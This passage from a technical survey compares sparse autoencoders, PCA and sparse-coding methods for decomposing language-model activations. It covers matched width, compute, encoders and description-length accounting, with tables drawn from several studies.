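| 12,288 (16d) | ReLU SAE | 7,243 | 366 | 4,679 | 0.86 |
| 12,288 (16d) | TopK SAE | 0 | 205 | 12,083 | 0.92 |
| 12,288 (16d) | Matching-pursuit SAE | 0 | 3,033 | 9,255 | 0.98 |

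At the same width of 12,288, the TopK SAE has 2.6 times as many usable components as the ReLU SAE, and its explained variance is 0.06 higher. The ReLU SAE's number of usable components falls between those of the TopK SAEs with widths of 3,072 and 6,144, whose explained variance is 0.03 to 0.05 higher than the ReLU SAE's. Some of the 12,288-wide TopK SAE's advantage may therefore come from having more usable components. The comparison is rough because the ReLU SAE's explained variance differed by about 0.01 between training runs.

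By contrast, at a width of 3,072, the matching-pursuit SAE has about 490 fewer usable components than the TopK SAE but explains more of the variance (0.98, compared with 0.89 for the TopK SAE). A shortage of usable components in the TopK SAE cannot explain this gap, which more likely comes from how the two methods choose their coefficients.

Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6 are 53 degrees apart and may well represent different things. The usable fraction excludes every member of a group of duplicates, although one of them would still be worth keeping. If all 517 duplicates came in pairs, keeping one from each pair would give the matching-pursuit dictionary about 2,800 distinct directions instead of 2,555.

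The number of dead components also depends on the training recipe. Choi and colleagues trained the TopK SAE with an additional loss that helps inactive components learn, while their ReLU SAE had only the usual L1 penalty. Their own method, which uses sparse coding, penalises similarity between components that are active together. It had no duplicates on GPT-2 at a width of 3,072, but it explained only 90% of the variance at an L0 of 34. Duplicates can also inflate the measured agreement between the components found in separate training runs.

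### When a larger dictionary is the point

Matching width can be a mistake. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the advantage of an SAE over PCA may be that it can learn more than d components, and restricting it to d would remove that advantage.

If dictionary size is unrestricted, a method can improve just by storing more examples. A larger dictionary also requires more bits to specify which components are active. If a larger dictionary is the claimed advantage, the comparison should show how much each method improves as its dictionary grows.

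Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND, which finds coefficients through repeated updates instead of a learned encoder, with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same width. They trained all three on 50 million tokens at widths from 16,384 to 524,288 components. One test measured how accurately a single component could classify text, averaged over 113 tasks. BeFOND's accuracy rose from 0.771 at the smallest width to 0.789 at the largest, while each SAE gained about 0.006. BeFOND's lead over the Matryoshka SAE therefore grew from about 0.003 to 0.015. A comparison at the smallest width alone would have found almost no difference between them. BeFOND also had about half as many parameters as the SAEs at each width, although its repeated updates require more computation.

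The SAEs may have gained little because 50 million tokens were too few to train so many components. Rarely active components receive few useful updates, and larger dictionaries tend to contain more of them. The study also includes published SAEs with 524,288 components, trained on 8 billion tokens, 160 times as many. They scored 0.774, the same as the Matryoshka SAE, which suggests that more data would not have helped much. This comparison is not conclusive, because the published SAEs use a different design, JumpReLU.

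Choi and colleagues found a larger effect of width on artificial data with known directions in 768 dimensions. They gave each SAE as many components as there were true directions, paired each component with a direction, and measured the average cosine similarity of the pairs. With 3,072 directions, ReLU and TopK SAEs both scored 0.98. With 9,216, the ReLU SAE scored 0.78 and the TopK SAE 0.23. The problem became harder as the dictionary grew, so the result does not isolate the effect of width, but it shows that methods that tie at one dictionary size may not tie at another.

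A plot against width is easiest to interpret if L0 stays fixed. When Choi and colleagues tested how well a few components can detect known concepts in images, they raised width and L0 together, from an L0 of 32 at 4d to 64 at 8d and 128 at 16d, so any change in those scores could come from either. Their reconstruction results cover all nine combinations of width and L0, so readers can separate the two effects. For the TopK SAE on GPT-2, quadrupling the width at an L0 of 32 raised explained variance from 0.89 to 0.92, while quadrupling L0 at a width of 4d raised it from 0.89 to 0.94.

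## The same compute and the same encoder

Of two decompositions with the same width and L0, one can need 60 times as much computation per token as the other. An SAE computes its coefficients with one matrix multiplication, while sparse coding searches for them, and a longer search usually gives a better reconstruction. A comparison that ignores compute therefore favours the method with the slower encoder, and readers may credit the dictionary with a result that came from the encoder.

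Researchers train a method once but run its encoder on every token they analyse, and both steps use compute. Producing the training data also uses compute, because the network has to process text to generate activations. Tuning multiplies the training compute by the number of runs needed to find good settings. A method can need little compute for one of these steps and a lot for another.

### Compute per token

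In the Gemma-2-2B example, d = 2,304, the width is 16,384 and 64 components are active. Multiplying an activation by a d × m matrix takes 2dm operations, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation.

| Encoder | Formula | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed PCA, 64 components | 2dk | 0.3 million |
| Adaptive PCA | 2d² | 11 million |
| SAE | 2dm | 75 million |
| FISTA, one iteration | 4dm | 151 million |
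| FISTA, 30 iterations | 30 × 4dm | 4.5 billion |
| Plain matching pursuit, 64 steps | k × 2dm | 4.8 billion |

FISTA is an iterative solver for sparse coding with an L1 penalty. Each iteration takes two large multiplications. The first multiplies the current coefficients by the dictionary to get a reconstruction, and the second multiplies the error by the transposed dictionary to compute how to change the coefficients. Rebuilding the activation from 64 final coefficients adds only 0.3 million operations for any of these methods.

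A network with 2 billion parameters needs roughly 4 billion operations per token, or two per parameter. An SAE encoder adds about 2% to that, while plain matching pursuit more than doubles it.

The amount of compute also depends on the implementation. Plain matching pursuit recomputes all m inner products at every step. If a program stores the inner products between all pairs of components beforehand, each step only updates m values, in about 2m operations. The total is then 2dm + 2mk, or 78 million operations, hardly more than for the SAE. The stored table has 268 million entries, and the program must recompute it whenever the dictionary changes, so this works better for a finished dictionary than for one still in training.

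Choi and colleagues measured operations and time on an H100 graphics processor, for SAEs on Pythia-160M (d = 768). Their own method runs 30 FISTA iterations, then 5 refitting steps that recompute the selected coefficients without the L1 penalty. Times are in microseconds per token.

| Width | L0 | TopK SAE | Matching-pursuit SAE | FISTA with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 32 | 4.7 million, 0.12 µs | 302 million, 2.38 µs | 326 million, 2.28 µs |
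| 6,144 | 64 | 9.4 million, 0.21 µs | 1,208 million, 8.38 µs | 651 million, 4.26 µs |
| 12,288 | 128 | 18.9 million, 0.37 µs | 4,832 million, 31.06 µs | 1,302 million, 8.22 µs |

The counts for matching pursuit are twice what the formula above gives, presumably because each step also includes a full multiplication to update the reconstruction. Matching pursuit needs slightly fewer operations than FISTA at an L0 of 32 but 3.7 times as many at 128, because it takes one step per active component while FISTA always takes 30 iterations.

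The number of operations does not fully determine the running time either. At a width of 3,072, a ReLU SAE needs the same 4.7 million operations as the TopK SAE but takes 0.04 µs instead of 0.12 µs. The TopK SAE probably spends the extra time finding the k largest values, which the operation count does not include.

### Training compute, data and tuning

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) applies this estimate to SAEs. An SAE has about 2dm parameters, so training takes about 12dm operations per token, or 453 million in the Gemma example. Fitting PCA takes about 2d² operations per token to accumulate the covariance matrix, plus one decomposition at the end. SAE training therefore takes about 43 times as many operations per token.

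These figures leave out the compute needed to run the network. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that a Gated SAE needs 50% more compute to train but usually takes much less than 50% longer, because much of the training time goes into generating activations or reading them from disk. For a large network, the number of training tokens may therefore matter more than the number of operations used to train on each one.

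Tuning effort is harder to count. PCA has almost nothing to tune, while an SAE needs a separate training run for each L0. Leask and colleagues point out that JumpReLU SAEs need searches that take a lot of compute to reach a particular L0, because no setting fixes L0 directly.

Too little tuning can make a baseline look much worse than it is. Choi and colleagues trained a plain sparse-coding version of their method on Pythia-160M, with 12,288 components and an L0 of about 113. It explained 69% of the variance, and 9,767 of its components were dead. Adding the refitting step raised the variance explained to 92%, at an L0 of 108, and left no dead components. Refitting took about 14% of the full method's training time. Someone who tested only the plain version could have concluded that sparse coding fails on language models. Choi and colleagues also left two related methods out of their comparison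 because they could not find settings that made training stable.

### Switch SAEs

The Switch SAE (Mudide et al., 2024) is the clearest example of how the choice of what to match can reverse a result. It divides the dictionary among N smaller TopK SAEs, called experts. A small matrix, the router, assigns a probability to each expert. Only the most probable expert processes the activation, and its output is multiplied by that probability so that training can adjust the router. A second loss term encourages the router to use all experts equally often.

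Training a TopK SAE of width m takes 6 × 2dm operations per token. For a Switch SAE of the same total width it is

6 × (dN + 2dm/N)

where dN is the router's share. For small N the router hardly matters, so eight experts reduce the cost by a factor of about eight.

Mudide and colleagues trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2, where d is 768, using about 820 million tokens. Their TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs all had 24,576 components. They compared these with Switch SAEs in two ways, at L0 values between 8 and 128:

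- **Matched on compute.** Each expert had 24,576 components, so a Switch SAE with 2, 4 or 8 experts had 49,152, 98,304 or 196,608 in total. Every activation still passed through only one expert, at roughly the cost of the TopK SAE.
- **Matched on width.** The 24,576 components were shared among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts, leaving between 1,536 and 192 for each. The Switch SAE then needed far less compute than the TopK SAE.

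The Switch SAEs beat the TopK, ReLU and Gated SAEs on both squared error and the network's own loss when compute was matched, and they did better with more experts. When width was matched, they did worse than the TopK SAE on both measures but mostly beat the ReLU and Gated SAEs. In a separate experiment at an L0 of 32, Switch SAEs often reached the same squared error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute.

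How much is lost at equal width depends on where the activations come from. The table compares TopK SAEs with 8-expert Switch SAEs at an L0 of 64. The GPT-2 SAEs have 24,576 components and the Gemma SAEs have 65,536. Loss recovered is 1 if replacing the activations with reconstructions leaves the network's loss unchanged, and 0 if it raises the loss as much as replacing them with zeros would.

| Activations | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
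|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| Gemma-2-2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

Mudide and colleagues tested 13 such sites. The Switch SAE recovered less of the loss at all of them. It explained less variance at 12 and the same amount at the other.

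Duplicated components are a likely reason. Each activation goes to only one expert, so several experts may have to learn the same component. In the Switch SAEs of equal width, 5% to 10% of components had a near copy (cosine similarity above 0.9), while the TopK SAEs had almost none. Adding experts saves compute but wastes more of the dictionary on duplicates, although the gap at equal width narrowed as the dictionaries grew.

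Both comparisons are fair, but they matter to different readers, so a paper that reported only one would mislead some of them. Someone with a fixed training budget and plenty of memory should choose the Switch SAE, while the TopK SAE is better for anyone who has to inspect every component by hand or store the dictionary on a small machine.

With 128 experts, the compute saving is 96-fold by Mudide and colleagues' own formula, although they describe it as up to 128-fold. For each token, the chosen expert uses 294,912 parameters and the router uses another 98,304, compared with 37.7 million for the TopK SAE. The router accounts for a quarter of the parameters used on any one token, though it holds only 0.3% of all parameters.

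### ITDA

ITDA, from May 2025, saves training compute by not using gradient descent. It needs only one pass over the training activations, and it adds an activation to its dictionary when the current dictionary's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The dictionary can start with the most common activations. Leask and colleagues scale each stored activation to length 1 and remove duplicates, since two similar activations in one batch can both exceed the threshold.

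ITDA reached its best performance after 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs in the comparison had trained on hundreds of millions. Leask and colleagues say ITDA trains in about 1% of the time an SAE takes, but their times for GPT-2 imply a smaller saving. ITDA took 8 minutes on average and an SAE took two to eight hours, which is 15 to 60 times as long. ITDA needed so little compute that they could apply it to Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, using a consumer graphics card and a million stored activations.

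At the same L0, ITDA preserved the network's loss less well than TopK SAEs on Pythia and much less well than SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. More data would probably not help, since ITDA's performance had already levelled off. Leask and colleagues do not recommend it as a general replacement where good SAEs already exist.

ITDA also shifts some of the compute from training to use. Suppose that an SAE in the Gemma example trains on 500 million tokens, which takes 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Building an ITDA dictionary of the same width from 1.2 million tokens takes at most 5.8 × 10¹⁵. But encoding a token by plain matching pursuit then takes 4.76 billion more operations than with the SAE, so both methods have used the same total compute after encoding about 46 million tokens. If we also count the compute for running a 2-billion-parameter network to collect the training activations, this point comes at about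 470 million tokens. With stored inner products, encoding takes almost the same compute for both methods, and ITDA keeps its advantage much longer.

ITDA does worse than a TopK SAE even though its encoder, matching pursuit, is stronger and it can use negative coefficients. If the TopK dictionary also used matching pursuit, ITDA would probably fall further behind, so the published gap probably understates the difference between the two dictionaries.

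### The amortisation gap

An SAE uses one learned encoder for all activations, which statisticians call amortised inference. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE cannot avoid this gap entirely if there are more components than dimensions.

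To prove this, suppose that every activation is an exact sum x = Dz of at most K of m components, where K is at least 2 and d is smaller than m. For simplicity, let all coefficients be zero or positive. An encoder matrix E turns the activation into Ex = Wz, where W is the m × m matrix ED.

When component i is active alone, the encoder's output for i must be exactly zᵢ, so Wᵢᵢ = 1. When components i and j are both active, the output for i is zᵢ + Wᵢⱼzⱼ, which equals zᵢ only if Wᵢⱼ = 0. This holds for every pair, so W must be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But W is the product of an m×d matrix and a d×m matrix, so its rank is at most d, and no such encoder exists. The argument also covers TopK and JumpReLU, because both leave the values they select unchanged.

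A search can recover the coefficients in cases where the one-step encoder fails. Under suitable conditions on the dictionary, compressed sensing guarantees this recovery if d is at least about K log(m/K). However, the theorem about the one-step encoder only rules out exact recovery of every possible sparse combination. It doesn't quantify the gap between the encoder and a search, and the encoder may still be nearly right on most of the activations a network produces.

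O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 components in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the coefficients, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than an SAE. When the methods were given the true dictionary, the best scores came from starting with the SAE's coefficients and improving them by search.

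In one test, O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders directly on the true coefficients. An encoder with a hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) overtook the SAE encoder only after a certain total number of operations, which was about the same for all hidden widths. In a larger version of the test, with 1,000 components in 200 dimensions, it did so at about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. A comparison that stopped earlier would probably have favoured the SAE encoder.

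They then trained three methods on 406 million tokens of GPT-2 activations, each with 16,896 components. The third, a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), is a form of sparse coding and took 100 steps per batch. The operation counts in the table are calculated from these sizes, with 4dm operations for each LCA step.

| Encoder | Operations per token | Normalised squared error | L0 | Dead components |
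|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, ReLU | 26 million | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% |
| MLP | 298 million | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% |
| LCA | 5.2 billion | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% |

The MLP encoder had a lower error than the SAE with fewer active components, and its components also scored higher on automated interpretability. But it used 11.5 times as much compute per token, which could have been used for a much wider SAE instead. LCA had the highest error, but with only about half as many active components, so we can't rank it against the SAE from this table. Its L0 also depends on treating coefficients below 0.00001 as zero.

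All three methods used the same learning rate and L1 penalty, but that penalty led to very different L0 values, so identical settings did not guarantee equal tuning. O'Neill and colleagues say their LCA was not optimised for experiments of this size. On the artificial data, an established sparse-coding solver clearly beat their own implementation.

### The same dictionary with another encoder

One can measure how much of a score comes from the encoder by replacing it while keeping the trained dictionary. Choi and colleagues did this on the artificial activations from the previous section, which have about 60 true components active at a time. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs, froze the dictionaries and recomputed the coefficients with FISTA. Dictionary match is the average cosine similarity between learned and true components.

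| Width | SAE | Dictionary match | L0, own encoder | L0, FISTA | Explained variance, own encoder | Explained variance, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | ReLU | 0.983 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| 3,072 | TopK | 0.982 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.812 | 0.920 |
| 6,144 | ReLU | 0.970 | 76.5 | 75.6 | 0.633 | 0.872 |
| 6,144 | TopK | 0.810 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.646 | 0.699 |
| 9,216 | ReLU | 0.777 | 62.5 | 92.8 | 0.434 | 0.585 |
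| 9,216 | TopK | 0.227 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| 12,288 | ReLU | 0.367 | 86.9 | 70.6 | 0.268 | 0.249 |
| 12,288 | TopK | 0.181 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.400 | 0.423 |

At a width of 3,072, replacing the ReLU SAE's encoder with FISTA raises its explained variance from 0.659 to 0.885, with the same dictionary and slightly fewer active components. The TopK SAE's explained variance is 0.153 higher than the ReLU SAE's when each uses its own encoder, but only 0.035 higher when both use FISTA. Over three quarters of the TopK SAE's lead therefore came from the encoder, which is consistent with the almost identical dictionary matches of 0.983 and 0.982.

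At 6,144, the order reverses. The TopK SAE is slightly ahead with its own encoder, at 0.646 against 0.633, but the ReLU SAE is far ahead with FISTA, at 0.872 against 0.699. The ReLU SAE uses about 16 more components per token, which explains some of its lead. But its dictionary is also much closer to the true one, which the original scores did not show.

Other cases in the table are less favourable. At 9,216, FISTA raises the ReLU SAE's L0 from 62.5 to 92.8, so part of the gain comes from using more components. At 12,288, both dictionaries are poor, and a better encoder hardly helps or does slightly worse while using fewer components.

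Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried the same idea on real activations, calling it inference-time optimisation. Their earlier experiment had suggested that Gated SAEs owe most of their advantage to better directions, but these included the encoder's directions as well as the dictionary's. To test the dictionaries alone, they discarded the encoders and computed all coefficients by gradient pursuit, a variant of matching pursuit that readjusts all selected coefficients at each step. They allowed no negative coefficients, because the SAEs had none.

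The best Gated dictionary was then only marginally better than the best ordinary one. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most sparsity levels, so the design improves the dictionary a little. But much of the Gated SAE's lead over ordinary SAEs seems to come from its encoder, which gets closer to what a search can achieve.

The best dictionary for a given L0 was often trained at a different L0. For reconstructions with 10 active components, ordinary dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than those trained at about 10. Matching L0 during training can therefore disadvantage a method whose best dictionary comes from training at a different L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that many very weak coefficients may also inflate the L0 of ordinary SAEs.

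### One routine for every dictionary

If a claim is about dictionaries, all of them should go through the same sparse-coding routine, with the same L0, rule about negative coefficients and number of iterations. It also helps to report each method's scores with its original encoder, because the difference shows how much the method gains from a better one. Since the routine can stop at any L0, varying L0 gives a whole frontier for each dictionary without retraining.

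Principal components are orthogonal, so subtracting one leaves the inner products with all the others unchanged. Matching pursuit therefore selects the k largest coefficients in order, which is the same as adaptive PCA. If coefficients can't be negative, each principal component needs a positive and a negative version. Matching pursuit may change how other simple methods work. For example, k-means normally represents each activation by one centroid with a coefficient of 1, but matching pursuit would rescale centroids and combine several of them.

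No routine is completely neutral, because a dictionary may suit the encoder with which it was trained. The matching-pursuit SAE in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* makes this clear. It runs matching pursuit during training and uses the dictionary itself for encoding, so it has no separate encoder matrix. If cₜ is the coefficient found at step t and rₜ is the part of the activation still unexplained, then

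‖rₜ‖² = ‖rₜ₋₁‖² − cₜ²

because each component has length 1. The error can therefore never increase from one step to the next. A TopK encoder offers no such guarantee.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* tested the method on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 components, it reconstructed the images better than four one-step SAEs at every L0 tested. With L0 fixed at 10, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the one-step SAEs levelled off. The components in its dictionary were more similar to one another than those in the one-step SAEs' dictionaries, but the ones it selected for any one image were less similar to one another. A one-step encoder would probably do badly with such a dictionary, because similar components all respond to the same activation. Trying two encoding routines would show whether the ranking of the dictionaries depends on which one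 is used.

In the GPT-2 comparison from the previous section, the matching-pursuit SAE explained 98% of the variance at an L0 of 32 and a width of 3,072, against 89% for TopK. By Choi and colleagues' count, it needs 64 times as many operations per token as TopK, so a TopK SAE with the same encoding budget could have 196,608 components. Quadrupling the TopK SAE's width added only 3 percentage points, so the extra width would probably close only part of the gap.

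### Whether the network could use the same coefficients

A better encoder may find coefficients that have no role in the network. Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeat an argument from earlier work that a network is unlikely to use features that only an iterative search can recover from an activation. The layers that read the activation begin with a matrix multiplication, much like an SAE encoder. On this view, the simple encoder is a useful restriction because it can only find features that those layers could also find. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave open whether this is true.

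A small example shows how a search can improve the reconstruction while choosing the wrong components. Let the dictionary contain a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (0, 1), and suppose that the network has built the activation (11, 10) as 11a + 10c. The inner products are 11 for a, 14.6 for b and 10 for c. With two active components:

- A one-step encoder that uses these inner products as coefficients selects b and a. The reconstruction is (19.76, 11.68), with a squared error of about 80, or 36% of the activation's squared length.
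- Matching pursuit selects b first, then a with a coefficient of 2.24. The squared error is 2.8, or 1.3%.

Matching pursuit reconstructs the activation far better, but it gives most of the weight to b, which the network did not use, and misses c entirely. A trained SAE can learn encoder directions that differ from its dictionary, so it might avoid giving weight to b. The example shows only that a low reconstruction error doesn't prove the coefficients are correct.

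O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to simple encoders too severe, because a transformer's activations come from many layers of computation. Their argument concerns how the network produces an activation, but the objection to more complex encoders is about how later layers read it. One later layer can do little more than an SAE encoder, but several in a row might carry out something like a search.

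The evidence from language models is mixed. Choi and colleagues tested how well the single best component of each dictionary could separate two kinds of text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 12,288 components and an L0 of about 128, the matching-pursuit SAE scored 0.67 on both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, while TopK scored 0.75 and 0.72. Their FISTA-based method, which also searches for its coefficients, scored 0.74 on GPT-2 and 0.73 on Pythia-160M, so the search itself does not seem to be the problem. The cause may be the greedy selection or the training procedure, which gave the matching-pursuit SAE only 10 steps per token, although it could continue to an L0 of about 128 in the test.

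## Counting bits instead of components

L0 does not measure the information needed to record which components are active. An SAE needs this record, but fixed PCA does not. If we count the bits for both the record and the coefficients, we can compare methods that differ in both L0 and width.

The description length of an activation is the number of bits a sender must transmit so that a receiver who already has the dictionary can rebuild the activation to a stated accuracy. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing the SAE with the shortest description length among those of equal accuracy. This applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a formal version of Occam's razor.

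### A bound on the number of bits

Suppose that each coefficient takes B bits. Naming one component out of m takes log₂ m bits, because n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Each active component therefore takes B + log₂ m bits, and the whole activation takes at most

L0 × (B + log₂ m)

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. They set B to 7, which is 8-bit precision without the sign bit, because SAE coefficients are never negative. They compare the SAE with two extremes: sending the raw activation, and using a one-hot code with a separate component for every possible 128-token text.

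| Code | Active components | Components to choose from | Bits per token, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 | no choice needed | 5,376 |
| One-hot code | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

The one-hot code would rank best of the three by L0 alone, even though it only memorises the data, but it ranks worst by number of bits.

However, the one-hot figure of 13,993 bits seems to be a mistake. It multiplies 7 by 1,999, the approximate logarithm of 50,257¹²⁸, but the bound adds them, which gives 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, but the one-hot code moves from last place to second. The figure for the raw activation also leaves out the sign, which neurons need, and including it gives 6,144 bits.

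Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair because the SAE is lossy, explaining 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are lossless. It may be more than slightly unfair. An ideal code for a normally distributed number with variance σ² uses ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits if the average squared error may be δ, and no other distribution with that variance requires more. If we also allow the raw activation to lose 7% of its variance, an ideal code needs at most 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,473 bits. The SAE's 1,405 bits are only 5% fewer. A better code would shorten the SAE's description too, but most of the nearly fourfold saving in the table comes from the difference in accuracy.

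### What the same bits would buy PCA

For an SAE with 64 active components out of 16,384, again with 7 bits per coefficient, the bound is 64 × (7 + 14) = 1,344 bits. With fixed PCA, the sender doesn't have to identify the components, but each coefficient needs a sign bit, for a total of 8 bits, so 1,344 bits can encode the coefficients of 168 principal components.

The bound is too generous to PCA because it includes bits for the order in which the SAE's components are listed, which carries no information. The sender only has to identify which 64 components are active, which takes log₂ (m choose L0) bits, or about 600 here instead of 896. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, counted the index bits this way for image patches and added log₂ m bits to state how many components are active. A TopK SAE doesn't need those extra bits because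 the number is always k. The SAE's total falls to about 1,048 bits, which is enough for 131 principal components. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) counts every code a TopK SAE could produce, and its formula gives the same total to within about one bit.

A comparison at an L0 of 64 is therefore quite unfair to fixed PCA, because it allows about half the components, or fewer, that the SAE's bits could encode. It is close to fair for adaptive PCA, which also needs bits to specify which components are sent. With the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, 1,048 bits can encode 73 adaptive components.

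PCA wouldn't necessarily win a fairer comparison. We can calculate the bits for Delisle and Tan's results on GPT-2 if we assume that both SAEs have 3,072 components. The FVU again leaves out the first principal component.

| Method | Active components | Bits per token | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 32 | 477 | 0.183 |
| Fixed PCA | 64 | 512 | 0.545 |
| Adaptive PCA | 64 | 826 | 0.362 |
| TopK SAE | 64 | 892 | 0.141 |

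The SAE with 32 active components needs fewer bits than either version of PCA and leaves about a third as much variance unexplained as fixed PCA. Delisle and Tan measured these errors with unrounded coefficients, and partly on different data, but neither difference seems likely to explain a gap this large. On GPT-2 at least, the SAE still outperforms PCA when we count bits instead of components.

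### Why minimising L0 leads to splitting

Suppose that two properties, A and B, can each be present or absent. The activation is v_A when only A is present, v_B when only B is present, their sum when both are, and zero when neither is. One dictionary has a component for each property and uses both when both are present. Another has three components, for A alone, B alone and the combination, and never uses more than one at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

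Ayonrinde and colleagues use this example to distinguish L0 from description length. L0 is p_A + p_B for the first dictionary and p_A + p_B − p_AB for the second, where p_AB is the probability that both properties are present. Splitting therefore lowers L0 if A and B ever occur together.

They count bits with the entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is the average number of bits needed to report whether a component is active, if it is active with probability p. The first dictionary takes H(p_A) + H(p_B) bits, and the second takes H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB) bits. The table gives both totals for properties that are each present 10% of the time.

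| Both present | Correlation | L0, two components | L0, three components | Bits, two components | Bits, three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

If A and B are independent, splitting lowers L0 but takes more bits. Once their correlation exceeds about 0.16, splitting takes fewer bits as well. This seems sensible, since a frequent combination may be worth representing with its own component.

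The result depends on reporting each component separately. Both dictionaries identify which of four states the activation is in, so a code that reported the state directly would need the same number of bits with either dictionary, 0.938 in the first row and 0.848 in the second. By contrast, under the simpler bound, one more component in the SAE with 16,384 components adds 0.006 bits per token, while each token that uses one component instead of two saves 21 bits. Splitting therefore gives a lower bound whenever the two properties occur together on more than about one token in 3,700, even if they are independent.

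SAEs for real networks split in similar ways. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" component that replaces separate ones for "red" and "triangle", with the same reconstruction loss and a lower L0. A related problem is absorption, where a general component stops responding in cases that a specialised one covers. A component for female names might respond to all of them except Lily, because Lily has its own component. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption can reduce an SAE's sparsity penalty while reconstruction stays perfect, so training for sparsity encourages it.

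Counting bits can favour keeping the general component. Suppose 10% of inputs show an animal and 5% show a bird. An SAE that minimises L0 learns "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which gives an L0 of 0.10 and takes 0.573 bits. A code that first records whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird has a higher L0 of 0.15 but takes 0.569 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this second code always takes fewer bits, though the saving here is under 1%.

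### The full cost of a description

The bound doesn't count the bits needed to store the reconstruction error or the dictionary. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, count bits for the coefficients, the error and the dictionary. Storing the error makes it possible to recover the image exactly, so differences in accuracy can't distort the comparison. They also require the total to be smaller than the raw data. In their 2010 experiments, images took 4.08 bits per pixel, about half the 8 bits needed for a pixel with 256 possible values.

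Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use a similar count to test whether components should be single directions at all. Their block-sparse featurizers group the dictionary into G blocks of b components. The Grassmannian version keeps the directions within each block at right angles. On each activation it uses the k blocks with the largest coefficient vectors, and the coefficients inside them can take any value, including negative ones. With b = 1, a block is a single direction and the method becomes a kind of SAE. The description length of an activation x is

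L_δ(x) = log₂ (G choose k) + L_δ(z) + L_δ(r) + L(D)/N

- The **support** term, log₂ (G choose k), identifies the active blocks.
- The **code** term, L_δ(z), covers their coefficients. Each direction in an active block takes ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, where σ² is the variance of its coefficient when the block is active, or none if σ² is below δ.
- The **residual** term, L_δ(r), applies the same rule to whatever the reconstruction missed, r = x − Dz.
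- The **dictionary** term, L(D)/N, spreads the cost of the dictionary over the N tokens that use it.

Using blocks can make the support term much smaller. Choosing 64 of 16,384 single directions takes 600 bits, while choosing 16 of 4,096 blocks with four directions each takes 148, and both give 64 coefficients. The dictionary term depends heavily on N, the number of tokens that share the dictionary. For the 4,096 blocks in 768 dimensions, the formula gives 125 bits per token when N is a million, but only 0.2 when N is a billion.

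The formula also needs a tolerated error δ, which they set by testing how accurate the activations must be to remain useful. They rounded activations from DINOv3, an image model, more and more coarsely and passed them to linear classifiers and predictors trained on the original activations. Accuracy at recognising and outlining objects hardly fell until the rounded activations explained less than about 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. They therefore tolerate an error of 20% in their main results, and repeat the analysis at 10%, 5% and 1%. However, rounding spreads its error over all dimensions, while an SAE's error may be concentrated in directions that matter more to a task.

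Across 96 settings of the Grassmannian version, the description was shortest for blocks of two to four dimensions, and shorter than for single directions at every G and k. Explained variance rose with b, so it could not have been used to choose the block size. In a separate measurement, Fel and colleagues allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, and the average block still mainly used about three.

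They describe the minima as shallow and trust the direction of the effect but not its size. In a second version, which doesn't require directions to be at right angles, the best block size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes as good as any block. They also suspect that blocks don't suit language models.

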